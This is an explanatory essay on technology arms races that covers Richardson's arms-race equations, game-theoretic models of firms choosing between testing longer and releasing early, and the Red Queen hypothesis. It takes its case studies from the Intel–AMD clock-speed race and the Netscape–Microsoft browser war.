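# Arms races in technology: why competitors keep improving their products, and when rivalry brings haste or caution

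## What an arms race is and how the idea reached technology firms

An arms race is a rivalry in which each side raises its effort or performance because the other has done so, often leaving their relative positions unchanged. The term arose in the nineteenth century to describe rivalry between armies and navies. Biologists later applied it to predators and prey, and business writers to companies that keep releasing faster chips, better browsers or more capable AI models. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the economist Ron Smith (2020) defines a military arms race as an enduring rivalry between two hostile powers that prompts both to acquire weapons competitively. In one of his examples, Britain aimed before the First World War to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so it needed a new battleship whenever either of those navies added one.

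In an arms race, each side increases its effort in response to the other's increases. Most competition between firms doesn't work this way. A bakery that brings out a new loaf because customers ask for it is competing, but it might well have done the same if it were the only bakery in town.

The word "race" can also mislead. Arms races lack the clear start and finish lines of athletic races, as the historian Joseph Maiolo points out in a passage that Smith cites. Some contests in technology do have a finish line. Two laboratories that want a patent on the same molecule are in a race to a finish, where only the first to arrive wins the prize. A week's delay can decide the outcome, and the loser's work may be worth almost nothing. Processor makers are in a continuing race, which has no end point and in which each new product is a chance to overtake the leader. A firm that loses one round can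 win the next if it survives, but there is no natural moment at which everyone stops to repair what they rushed. Competitors do not always know which kind of race they are in. A firm that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead soon will behave as if the finish line were near, whether or not there is one.

### Richardson's equations

The first well-known mathematical account of an arms race came from Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist who also did important work on the mathematics of weather. Richardson served in the Friends Ambulance Unit during the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. His model follows the level of arms of two countries, x and y, over time:

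dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each line is how fast one country's arms are growing. Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, explain the constants on the right. The constants k and l stand for mutual fear, which makes each side build faster the more arms the other has. The constants a and b stand for internal restraints, which Richardson called "fatigue and expense" and which slow the buildup more as a country's own stock grows. The constants g and h stand for ill will that would persist even if nobody had any arms, or for goodwill if they are negative.

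For two firms, x and y might be research budgets or the speed of their best chips. The constant k measures how strongly one firm responds to the other, a measures how much cost holds it back, and g covers every reason to improve that would exist without a rival, such as customers who want a better product.

Suppose k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, and both sides start from nothing. At first each grows at a rate of 10. When both have reached 10, the pull from the rival is 5, the brake is 10 and the constant push is 10, so growth has slowed to 5. At 20, the brake of 20 cancels the pull of 10 and the push of 10, and both sides stay there. If they had started at 30 each, they would have come down to 20.

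If k and l rise to 1.2 and nothing else changes, then when each side reaches 20, the pull is 24, the brake 20 and the push 10. Both sides are therefore still growing, at a rate of 14, and that rate keeps rising. After ten units of time, each side is at about 320 and growing without limit, compared with just below 20 in the first case.

The two cases differ in whether ab, the product of the two brakes, is greater than kl, the product of the two reactions. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, derives this condition by setting both growth rates to zero and solving for the balance point, x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), with a matching formula for y. Both sides move towards that point from wherever they start if ab > kl, and away from it if ab < kl. In the runaway example the formula gives −50, which two sides with positive stocks of arms can never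 reach.

Because the condition depends on products, one highly reactive side is not enough to cause a runaway. With k = 2 and l = 0.3, and the brakes still at 1, the first side reacts strongly and the second only slightly, and they settle at 75 and 32.5. The ill-will terms are not part of the condition either. They change where the balance point lies, but not whether the sides approach it, so two countries that bear each other goodwill can still run away if they react strongly enough and start with enough arms. Richardson concluded from this that much of what people blame as aggressive intention "is really only defensiveness", a remark quoted in the Florida State University notes.

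Richardson also tried a version in which each side reacts to the gap between itself and its rival instead of to the rival's level. This version is always stable. If the two firms in the runaway example reacted only to the gap, they would settle at 10 each, the same level each would have reached alone, because once they are level there is no gap to react to. Richardson judged this version inadequate because arms races do occur, though he had no doubt that this kind of rivalry has some effect. The result suggests that a race between equal firms needs more than a wish to keep level to sustain it, such as a wish to be ahead or a stream of new technical possibilities.

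The number of rivals and the delay in their reactions both complicate the model in ways that matter for technology markets. Smith notes that among three countries each pair may be stable while the three together are not. If each side reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, and the brake is 1, any two of them alone would settle down. With all three, each side faces a combined pull of 1.2, which exceeds the brake and produces the runaway case. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a lag in decision-making to a more elaborate version of the model and finds that the balance breaks down once the lag passes a critical length. The result is either a "chronic arms race" or a "powder keg", depending on the constants. A new processor takes years to design, so a chip maker's answer to a rival can also arrive long after the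 move that prompted it.

Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the total, and the points fell almost on a straight line, with a slope that implied a runaway arms race. But there were only four points, and Smith describes a more serious problem. Spending would also grow exponentially if each country had a powerful arms industry pushing for more, or if both were responding to a third country. Later researchers fitted the equations to longer runs of data and found little evidence of stable relationships of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit best from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*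 also criticises the theory itself, calling its stability condition "hardly profound or surprising".

In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) counted only three great arms races in history, too few for statistics, and called describing nations with differential equations a caricature. The article also discusses a version of the equations that Richardson had published in 1939, which includes a term for submission on the grounds that governments build arms partly to intimidate their enemies. The commercial equivalent would be a firm that leaves the market after seeing how much its rival spends.

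The difficulty that Smith describes applies fully to firms. If two chip makers' products improve together, that alone does not show whether the firms are responding to each other or both buying better machines from the same supplier.

### Testing longer or releasing now

Richardson described his equations as a picture of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory, by contrast, is the mathematical study of deliberate choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known model of an arms race is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does.

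Two hypothetical firms have competing products that are almost ready. Each can test for another six months or release now. The figures below are invented profits in millions of pounds.

| | Firm B tests longer | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests longer** | A 30, B 30 | A 10, B 40 |
| **Firm A releases now** | A 40, B 10 | A 20, B 20 |

If B tests, A earns 30 by testing and 40 by releasing. If B releases, A earns 10 by testing and 20 by releasing. So A earns more by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and earn 20 each, although each would have earned 30 if both had tested.

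That result is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both firms release, one that switches to testing drops from 20 to 10. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and here both firms would do better if both tested. But "both test" is not an equilibrium, because either firm could then go from 30 to 40 by releasing instead.

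The outcome depends heavily on the first-mover advantage, the extra gain from releasing before a rival does. In the table it is 10, the difference between 40 and 30. If buyers instead punished a faulty product, so that a firm releasing alone earned only 25, each firm would prefer to test as long as the other tested, since 30 is more than 25. Each would still prefer to release if the other released, since 20 is more than 10. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has two equilibria, one in which both firms test and one in which both release.

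Which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With these figures, a firm should test if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test too. Below that, the risk of being left behind with 10 outweighs the chance of getting 30. Two firms that both want to be careful can therefore both rush because neither trusts the other to wait.

In an assurance game, convincing evidence that the other firm is still testing can be enough to keep each firm testing. Such evidence does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that knows its rival will wait still gains £10 million by not waiting. The firms instead need a rule that binds every competitor at once, or something that changes the payoffs. For example, a fine of more than £10 million for releasing an untested product would make testing the better choice whatever the other firm did.

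Repeated competition can also help. If the same two firms compete over successive products, each can threaten to answer a rushed release with one of its own, and the threat may keep both patient. This works only if there is a next round, so it is more promising in a continuing race than in one that ends when someone wins.

None of this shows which table describes a given industry. Smith observes that game-theory papers on arms races tend to use historical examples to motivate the mathematics and seldom try to test it. Executives who say they would wait if their competitors did are describing an assurance game. Their firms may still be in a prisoner's dilemma, and they give up nothing by saying so in either case.

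### The Red Queen

Biologists reached a similar idea in a different way. In 1973 the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published a paper on how long groups of species last in the fossil record. He found that the chance of extinction within a group stayed roughly constant however long its members had already existed, though one might expect lineages that had survived for a long time to have become good at surviving. Several leading journals rejected the paper, and Van Valen founded a journal to publish it (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*).

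Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also evolving. A rabbit that runs faster gains little if foxes also become faster. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) wrote that species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet on average their fitness does not change.

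Researchers disagree about how often this happens in nature. Solé reports good support from experiments on hosts and parasites, but also describes a rival "Court Jester" view, in which climate and other physical changes drive evolution over long periods. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) raise a stronger doubt in *Reining in the Red Queen*. In their simple game with three species, all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes.

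In 1979 Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, brought the military term into the argument and made it more exact. They distinguished an ordinary race, in which one fox chases one rabbit, from an arms race, in which the fox and rabbit lineages evolve against each other over many generations. They compared this to submarines and ships. One submarine hunts one ship, but designers on both sides learn from earlier failures and build better models. Under their "life-dinner principle", the rabbit lineage faces stronger pressure to improve, because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Similarly, a small company with one product has more reason to improve it than a rival conglomerate that sells fifty, because losing could put the small company out of business.

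Dawkins and Krebs also note that species competing for the same resource tend to diverge rather than escalate. Similarly, a company may look for a different kind of customer instead of matching its rival feature for feature. They add that an arms race can end when one side drives the other to extinction, when one side reaches a point where further change brings it no benefit, or when both settle into a state that suits them. Other arms races never settle and go through repeated cycles.

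William Barnett and Morten Hansen applied the Red Queen to companies in a 1996 paper, which Solé lists among the descendants of Van Valen's idea. They replaced natural selection with learning. A firm that is doing well enough has little reason to change. When a competitor takes some of its business, its results fall below what its managers consider acceptable, and they look for improvements until results recover. This makes the firm a tougher competitor, so its rivals' results suffer and they look for improvements too. Barnett and Hansen tested this on the failure rates of Illinois banks and found the pattern they expected, but the benefit depended on when a bank had competed. Recent experience of competition helped it survive, while lessons from the distant past could harm it because the bank had become skilled at something that no longer mattered. Barnett later extended the argument in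 a book that, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, studies computer manufacturers as well as commercial banks.

*The Red Queen effect* (Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues, 2008) provides more direct evidence on moves and countermoves, drawn from more than 4,700 competitive actions by firms in several industries. An action improved the performance of the firm that took it, but it also led rivals to act more often and more quickly, which reduced the first firm's performance. According to *Research by Curt Grimm and Ken Smith*, an account from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, the team identified almost 77,000 press articles on the major competitors in 11 American industries, extracted the actions from them and counted the days until a rival responded.

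This is much better evidence that firms react to each other than two budgets rising together, since it links particular responses to particular moves. It is weaker evidence about technology, because the actions counted included price cuts, added capacity and marketing as well as new products. The strength of the effect depended on the industry and the firm's market position.

### What the military word gets wrong about products

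In Richardson's model, arms are a burden to both sides. If two countries with equal forces each scrap half, neither is weaker relative to the other, and both have more money to spend on other things. Products are different because people buy and use them. If two chip makers had each improved their processors half as fast over the past thirty years, their market shares might be the same today, but everyone who owns a computer would be worse off. The Red Queen's remark fits the firms' relative positions but not their customers, whose computers have improved a great deal.

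For the same reason, an agreement that would be welcome between two navies can be harmful between two companies. A treaty to build fewer battleships saves taxpayers money, but two manufacturers who agree to bring out fewer improvements are forming a cartel and gain at their customers' expense.

The payoff table has the same gap, since it records only what the two firms earn and leaves out the effects on everyone else. Buyers may gain from an early release because they get the product six months sooner, but they and others may also be harmed if it is faulty. The danger that one competitor's speed creates for others is a hazard externality, and a firm that looks only at its own profits will give it too little weight. If that danger is small, the public may benefit greatly from rivalry that looks wasteful to the firms. The military comparison fits better when the danger is large, which is one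 reason why researchers have built mathematical models of AI races and why others dispute whether AI is an arms race at all.

Calling a rivalry an arms race does not explain why the rivals kept improving their products, or show whether they became more or less careful. They may have been responding to each other, or to customers and technical opportunities that would have led them to improve anyway. Their position in the market may matter too. Economists describe a replacement effect, in which a dominant firm has less reason to innovate because its new product takes sales from its old one, and an escape-competition effect, in which a firm has more reason to innovate because a close rival is reducing its profits. Competitors can lower their standards to keep up, in a race to the bottom, or one firm's higher standards can lead the others to raise theirs, in a race to the top. The speed of a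 race does not show which of these happened, so finding out takes separate evidence on how long the firms tested their products, what they released and who was harmed when it failed.

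## Intel and AMD: whether a rival makes a chip maker improve faster

Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) make the processors in most personal computers. A processor works through a program in steps timed by an internal clock, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second. A one-gigahertz (1 GHz) chip ticks a billion times a second, and an 800-megahertz (MHz) chip ticks 800 million times. From 1999 to 2004 the two firms competed mainly to sell the chip with the fastest clock, and processors improved a great deal. A detailed economic study of the two firms found that processors would have improved slightly faster if AMD had never existed, but that buyers would have paid much more for them.

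### Two days apart

AMD had a reputation for cheaper, inferior chips until 1999, when it released the Athlon, a processor fast enough to compete with Intel's best. AMD shipped only about a million Athlons that year, but MicroDesign Resources (2000), a publisher of chip industry analysis, called the arrival of competition for Intel's top chips a watershed.

Intel demonstrated a 1 GHz Pentium III to software and hardware developers in February 1999 (Intel, 1999), but did not launch a 1 GHz chip until 8 March 2000, two days after AMD began shipping a 1 GHz Athlon. According to the trade journalist Diefendorff (2000), in *Athlon Wins Race to 1GHz by Hair*, Intel had brought its announcement forward by several months because of rumours about AMD's plans, and AMD then hurried to be first. Diefendorff suspected that neither firm would have announced such a chip so soon without the other.

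Customer demand did little to drive the race to 1 GHz. Diefendorff described demand for 1 GHz processors as "vanishingly small", since most software ran well at 600 MHz. The firms wanted the prestige, and investors rewarded it. CNNfn's *AMD leads Intel in chip race* (2000) reported that AMD's shares rose nearly 14% on the day. Intel then priced its chip at $990 against AMD's $1,299. Diefendorff thought Intel might have been giving up some profit to damage AMD's, which it could easily afford because it did not expect to sell many of the chips.

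Intel's and AMD's 1 GHz chips were apparently their existing 800 MHz parts running at a slightly higher voltage. The rivalry led the companies to launch sooner, but neither had a new design, which would have been a much greater achievement.

### Why clock speed became the measure

How quickly a processor finishes a task depends on its clock speed, how much work it does at each tick, and how long it waits for data from memory, which does not speed up when the clock does. Clock speed was the only one of the three that a shopper could read off a label. Clark (2003) recounted in *Change of Pace* that Intel encouraged buyers to judge chips by clock speed. Once they did, a chip maker that ignored it would lose sales. Scores on public leaderboards later came to play a similar role for AI models.

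Clock speed was only a loose guide to performance. When Intel launched its 1 GHz chip, it reported a score of 188 on a test of common office and internet software, against 170 for its 800 MHz chip (Intel 2000). The computer was about 11% faster on this test, although its clock was 25% faster. AMD's Athlon kept frequently used data in a separate store, or cache, that ran at a fraction of the processor's speed. To reach 1 GHz, AMD had to reduce that fraction from two-fifths to a third, so the cache ran at 333 MHz, slightly slower than the 340 MHz cache in the 850 MHz chip. Diefendorff expected Intel's 1 GHz chip to beat the 1 GHz Athlon on nearly every mainstream test.

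The measure also affected the design of later chips. With the Pentium 4, which followed the Pentium III, Intel accepted less work per tick to get more ticks per second. Its Israeli engineers took the opposite approach with the Pentium M, a laptop chip released in 2003. At 1.7 GHz it performed about as well as earlier laptop chips at 2.4 GHz and used less than a third of the power. Clark described long, emotional arguments inside Intel over the project, because some engineers' pride depended on their chips' speed ratings.

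### The recall of the 1.13 GHz Pentium III

Intel regained the lead on 31 July 2000 with a 1.13 GHz Pentium III. Intel (2000) gave it a score of 208 on the same office test, against 197 for the 1 GHz version, so a 13% faster clock produced about 6% more performance. Reviewers soon found that the new chip was unreliable. All three samples they tried failed while compiling the Linux operating system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Admits Problems With Pentium III 1.13 GHz*, an account by one of the reviewers. Compiling translates the system's source code into a form that the processor can run, which keeps the processor busy for a long time.

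On 28 August 2000, Intel stopped shipping its 1.13 GHz Pentium III and recalled the chips it had sold. Hours earlier, AMD had announced that it was shipping a 1.1 GHz Athlon. An Intel spokesman quoted in *Intel conducts chip recall* (Richtmyer, 2000) said that a circuit could fail with certain software at certain voltages and temperatures. Krewell (2000) concluded in *Intel Recalls 1.13GHz Pentium III* that Intel had pushed an ageing design to its limit. Intel planned to test the chip for about two more months and find a better way to screen out bad chips before releasing it again.

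It is reasonable to put some of the blame on the race with AMD. Williams (2000) wrote in *Intel Chip Setbacks Heighten Strategy Concerns* that Intel had been rushing out products to keep up with AMD. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, attributed the year's mistakes partly to competition from AMD and partly to Intel now making dozens of products instead of one. Several of the failures came from Intel's decision to promote a new type of memory, a decision that had little to do with AMD. The most expensive, at $200 million, was the May recall of about a million circuit boards with a faulty memory component. Recalling the 1.13 GHz chip cost almost nothing because Intel had shipped so few.

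Intel became more careful afterwards, although AMD was as close a rival as before. Analysts told Williams that Intel had slowed development and testing to avoid further embarrassment. It cancelled a low-cost chip with a persistent fault and, according to PC makers, delayed the Pentium 4 by about three weeks because of a problem with graphics cards. Outsiders could easily detect a faulty processor, and the faults hurt Intel itself, so the hazard externality was small and Intel had its own reasons to be more careful. A company would have a much weaker reason to slow down if its product's faults appeared years later or harmed people who never bought it.

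### How heat ended the race

A processor's power consumption rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. When AMD raised its processor's speed from 850 MHz to 1 GHz, the faster clock increased power consumption by about 17%, and the step from 1.7 to 1.8 volts increased it by another 12%. Consumption rose from 45 watts to almost 60, all of which turned into heat.

For decades, engineers had escaped this problem by making transistors smaller, which allowed them to run faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. Diefendorff therefore expected clock speeds to keep rising by about 60% a year for at least a couple of years. As late as February 2002, the New York Times published Markoff's (2002) *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*. But by then the crucial parts of the newest transistors were only five or six layers of atoms thick,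 as The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) explains. Current leaked through them even when the transistors were switched off, so making transistors smaller no longer kept the heat down.

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its next Pentium 4 design, and moved the engineers to dual-core chips, which put two processors on one piece of silicon. *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* (R&D World) reported that this brought the dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months. An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had played no part in the decision. Craig Barrett, Intel's chief executive, was franker in October, after Intel had also dropped a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4. He told Gibson (2004), in *Intels Barrett*, that the industry could not continue its "gigahertz war" because the chips gave off too much heat. Intel's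 fastest chip stayed at 3.8 GHz, about 760 times the clock speed of its 5 MHz processor of 1979.

The race for higher clock speeds ended because heat made them impractical, not because the firms agreed to stop or one of them won. The rivalry then moved to other features. Intel had already copied one from AMD in February 2004, when it announced that its mainstream chips would handle data in 64-bit units, which lets a computer use far more memory. Intel had also begun to find that it could do well without frequent speed increases. In 2003 it raised the speed of its desktop chips only once, compared with six times in 2002, and still gained market share from AMD.

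### What a firm gains by improving

In the gigahertz race, Intel and AMD each changed their launch dates because of the other. That doesn't establish whether their rivalry made processors improve faster over a decade, and economists have long disagreed about how to answer that question for any industry.

In 1962 the American economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has a weak reason to innovate, because most sales of a new product would replace sales of its old one. This is known as the replacement effect. Suppose a firm with no rivals earns £100 million a year from its current chip and would earn £130 million from a better one. The better chip would add only £30 million a year to its earnings, whereas a newcomer with no existing chip might gain £80 million a year from it. If development costs the equivalent of £50 million a year, only the newcomer will develop the chip.

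Joseph Schumpeter had argued the opposite in 1942, that market power encourages innovation. A firm pays for research in the hope of making a profit, which competition can remove. If the new chip now cost £25 million to develop, and rivals would quickly copy it and cut the newcomer's profit to £20 million, only the monopolist would find it worth developing. The two arguments are compatible, because Arrow's depends on what a firm already earns before it innovates and Schumpeter's on what it can keep afterwards.

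*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combined them in a model of an industry with two firms, which are always either level or one step apart. A leader earns a fixed profit, a laggard earns nothing, and level firms earn something in between, depending on how hard they compete. The figures below are invented and are in millions of pounds a year, with a leader earning 100.

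| | Gentle competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit of a leader** | 100 | 100 |
| **Profit of each level firm** | 50 | 10 |
| **Profit of a laggard** | 0 | 0 |
| **Gain to a level firm from moving ahead** | 50 | 90 |
| **Gain to a laggard from drawing level** | 50 | 10 |

Fierce competition lowers the profits of firms that are level with each other, so a level firm gains 90 by pulling ahead instead of 50. This is the escape-competition effect. But a laggard that catches up would also earn those lower profits, so its gain from catching up falls from 50 to 10. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect.

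The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on whether the firms are usually level or one is usually ahead, which also depends on competition. When competition is mild, laggards catch up quickly and level firms are in no hurry to pull ahead, so the firms are often level, and more competition makes them innovate faster. When competition is already fierce, level firms soon separate and laggards are slow to catch up, so one firm is usually ahead, and more competition mostly discourages the laggard from innovating. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, forming an inverted U on a graph.

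In the model, π is the leader's profit as a share of the industry's sales, Δ is the fraction of π that a level firm gains by moving ahead, and h is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying. Each level firm innovates at the rate n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h, and a laggard at √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n. With π = 0.5 and h = 0.3, the industry takes 0.785 steps per unit of time when level firms collude fully (Δ = 0.5). The rate peaks at 0.804 when Δ is 0.725, then falls to 0.790 when competition leaves level firms no profit (Δ = 1). Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, as predicted, but with these figures the changes are very small. As Δ rises from 0.5 to 1, the share of time the firms spend level falls from 42% to 27%. Other values of h can remove the peak, so that innovation only rises or only falls.

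Aghion and colleagues then looked for the curve in data on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and competition by how thin the industry's profit margins were. Patenting was highest where margins were about 5% of sales, and lower where they were thinner or wider. Because successful inventors may drive out their rivals, innovation could also affect competition, so they checked the result using changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found the same shape. It also appeared when they used research spending instead of patents, but they had too little data for that result to be statistically significant.

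Intel's margins were far above 5%. Clark put its gross margin in 2003 at between 51% and 60%. Gross margins leave out research and other costs, but Intel was still clearly on the side of the curve where competition is weak, so a stronger rival should have made it innovate faster. However, the model differs from the processor market in two important ways. Leaders in the model never innovate, because a laggard automatically copies the leader's last step whenever the leader takes a new one, but Intel spent heavily on research while it was ahead. The model also assumes that customers use up what they buy, though a processor can last for many years.

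### Intel without AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) focuses on the long life of processors. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases replaced an older machine. Someone whose computer still works doesn't need another unless the new one is clearly better, so a firm that sells long-lasting products competes with everything it has already sold. Even a monopolist in this position has to keep improving its products to keep selling them. Clark described the same pressure from Intel's side. By the late 1990s most people no longer needed the newest chip for office work and the web and could keep their PCs for years, and in 2001 Intel's revenue fell by 21%.

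Goettler and Gordon built a model of the industry and fitted it to 48 quarters of data from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD together sold 95% of PC processors. The data covered prices, production costs, market shares, research spending and what households already owned. They measured quality by performance tests instead of clock speed. In each quarter of the model, both firms choose a price and a research budget. Successful research raises a chip's quality by 20%, and spending more makes success more likely. The same spending is more likely to succeed for a firm that is behind, because it can learn from the leader. Consumers compare the new chips with the one they have and decide whether to buy now or wait for something better or cheaper.

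Buyers would pay an estimated $51 more for a 20% faster chip that they planned to use for four years, but $194 more for an Intel chip than for an equally good one from AMD. Without this strong preference for Intel, the model could not explain why AMD's share never exceeded 22% while it had the faster product.

Goettler and Gordon then simulated the industry 10,000 times for each of several situations. The table shows four of these situations, along with the choices of an imaginary planner who cares equally about firms and consumers. Innovation is the chance that the best available chip improves by one 20% step in a quarter. Consumer surplus is the value that buyers get beyond what they pay, summed over the simulation with later years counting for less.

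| | Innovation | Average price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intel and AMD** | 0.599 | $194 | $2,978 billion |
| **Intel alone** | 0.624 | $297 | $2,857 billion |
| **Two identical Intels** | 0.501 | $147 | $3,012 billion |
| **Two identical Intels that cannot learn from each other** | 0.438 | $158 | $3,068 billion |
| **Planner** | 0.869 | $44 | $4,032 billion |

Innovation would be about 4.2% faster with Intel alone. Over ten years, that means about 25 improvements in chip speed instead of 24, so the best chip would end up some 20% faster than with AMD in the market. Intel alone would spend about twice as much on research as the two firms together, and most of the extra money would achieve little. It would spend more because each upgrade would be worth more to it. Intel would still have to persuade owners to replace their chips, but without AMD it could charge about 50% more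 for the new ones.

Consumers would lose more from those prices than they gained from the faster progress, and their surplus would fall by about $12 billion a year. They would also replace their chips less often, with the average buyer waiting for a chip 410% better than the old one, compared with 261% when AMD is in the market. So the best chip on sale would be faster, but the chips in people's computers would be further behind it. Intel's extra profits would slightly exceed consumers' losses, so total surplus would be about 1% higher with Intel alone. In this model, AMD mainly made processors cheaper.

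AMD accused Intel of rewarding PC makers that used only Intel's chips, and Intel paid $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the claims. Simulations using the same approach give an awkward result for competition policy: innovation is fastest when Intel shuts AMD out of half the market, and consumers gain most, though only slightly, when it shuts AMD out of 40%. The model does not include the PC makers, whose decisions may depend on what they expect to happen next. Eizenberg, Pechy and Sovinsky, who studied Intel's restrictions, suggest that a PC maker may be more willing to adopt a rival's chips if lawsuits make the restrictions likely to end soon.

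### How much weight the estimate can bear

Goettler and Gordon acknowledge that the number of firms never changes in their data. AMD was in the market in all 48 quarters, so they could not observe Intel without it. They calculated the result for Intel alone from estimated costs and preferences, so it depends on how accurate their model is. A standard statistical test rejects the model, which they attribute to its being much simpler than the real industry. In the simulations, Intel's chips are at least as good as AMD's in 93% of quarters, compared with 83% in the data. The model therefore understates how often AMD was ahead, which is when Intel faced the strongest competition.

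In the model, whether competition slows or speeds up innovation also depends on the assumptions. If many more people had been buying their first computer, Intel alone would have had less need to win over existing owners and could have innovated more slowly than the two firms together. If each firm had learned only about 40% as much from the other as Goettler and Gordon estimated, two equal firms would have innovated 11% faster than one. The result also reverses if firms set prices without considering that a sale today means one fewer customer tomorrow. But the estimated consumer tastes are far from the values at which competition would have sped up innovation, so small errors in those estimates would not reverse the result. A 4.2% difference is small in either direction. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AMD did not greatly speed Intel up than that it slowed Intel down.

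Later events seem to favour the opposite view, though not conclusively. AMD fell well behind in the early 2010s and returned in March 2017 with Ryzen, desktop processors with up to eight cores. Intel's mainstream desktop chips had offered no more than four for about a decade. Intel released one with six in October 2017 and one with eight a year later, so it looks as if Intel had made little effort until it had a serious rival again. But processors take so long to design that Intel must have begun work on the six-core chip before Ryzen went on sale. Intel was also having serious trouble with its next manufacturing process, which would have slowed it down with or without a rival. The number of cores, like clock speed, is also only a rough guide to performance.

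Before 2017, Intel had a weak rival, and Goettler and Gordon's simulations suggest that this can be worse for innovation than having none. When two identical firms cannot learn from each other, one eventually falls so far behind that it stops trying. The leader then faces little threat, but the laggard's cheaper chips still limit what it can charge for an upgrade, and innovation is the slowest in the table. If Intel was in a similar position in the early 2010s, AMD's recovery could have made Intel innovate faster, even though Intel would also have innovated faster with no rival.

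## Web browsers: what happened when the competition stopped and restarted

Goettler and Gordon had to simulate Intel without AMD, but Microsoft actually lost its main rival in web browsers, the programs people use to read websites. Netscape and Microsoft competed hard from 1995, Microsoft had almost the whole market by 2002, and new rivals appeared from 2004. Microsoft let five years pass between major versions of its browser while it had no serious competitor, and released the next one after Firefox had begun to take its users. However, other things changed over the same years, including how much damage hackers did.

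### Netscape against Microsoft

Netscape's Navigator, released in December 1994, was the first widely popular graphical browser sold for profit. Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in July 1995. Slivka (2021), who led Microsoft's first browser team, recalled in *6/15/2022* that the team started with six people and an eight-week development plan.

Much of what outsiders know about the contest comes from *United States v. Microsoft*, an antitrust case that went to trial in 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued the *Findings of Fact* in November 1999. An appeals court later removed Jackson from the case for discussing it with journalists, but let the findings stand.

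Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on Internet Explorer and expanded the team to over 1,000 developers by 1999. The first version was clearly worse than Navigator. Some reviewers rated version 3, released in late 1996, as highly as Navigator, and a year later reviewers were about evenly split between Navigator and version 4. Netscape had to improve Navigator fast enough to compete and had to stop charging for it. The court accepted that consumers gained from both changes.

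Microsoft did not expect to make money from the browser, but it feared that programmers would start writing software for Navigator instead of Windows, which would let customers switch to another operating system without losing their programs. According to the court, Microsoft might have given the browser away and spent close to $100 million a year even without this fear, because customers wanted to use the web and IBM was already planning to include a browser in its own operating system. The court thought the fear explained the more expensive measures, such as paying the internet provider AOL for each subscriber it moved to Internet Explorer.

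In December 1996 a senior Microsoft executive, James Allchin, argued that copying Netscape's features would never defeat a product with 80% of the market, and that Microsoft should make more use of Windows. Microsoft had already prohibited PC makers from removing Internet Explorer. It then built the browser into Windows 98 with no way to uninstall it, and made Windows open it in some situations even for people who had chosen Netscape's Navigator. Because of this rivalry, Microsoft also delayed Windows 98, which supported new hardware, until Internet Explorer 4 was ready, knowing that PC makers would miss the Christmas season.

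Microsoft made computers less safe by mixing browser code into the files that ran Windows. A browser crash became more likely to bring down the whole machine, and a virus that got in through the browser could spread more easily. This was a hazard externality, because some of the people at risk used Navigator or did not want to browse the web at all. The court found no technical justification for Microsoft's refusal to supply Windows without the browser.

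The two firms also made the web harder to build for. Their 1997 browsers had incompatible ways of moving parts of a page around, so a designer had to write the page twice or choose one browser. Microsoft deliberately did something similar with Java, a programming language meant to work on any computer. Its tools for Java programmers switched on Windows-only extensions by default, with no warning. One employee had suggested that programmers would use them "without ever realizing they are building win32-only java apps".

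Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to 36%. By 2002 Internet Explorer had about 96%, according to *Dean Hachamovitch*, Lindberg's interview with the manager who later ran the Internet Explorer team.

### Five years between versions

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001, disbanded the browser team soon afterward, and did not release Internet Explorer 7 until late 2006. Joel on Software's *Internet Explorer 7.0* (June 2003) reported that "virtually no work" had been done on the browser for a couple of years and that the alternatives had been stuck in long rewrites. An unnamed Microsoft executive, quoted by Willison (2004), said the company had broken up the group "after killing Netscape" and had recently rebuilt it because Firefox was gaining users.

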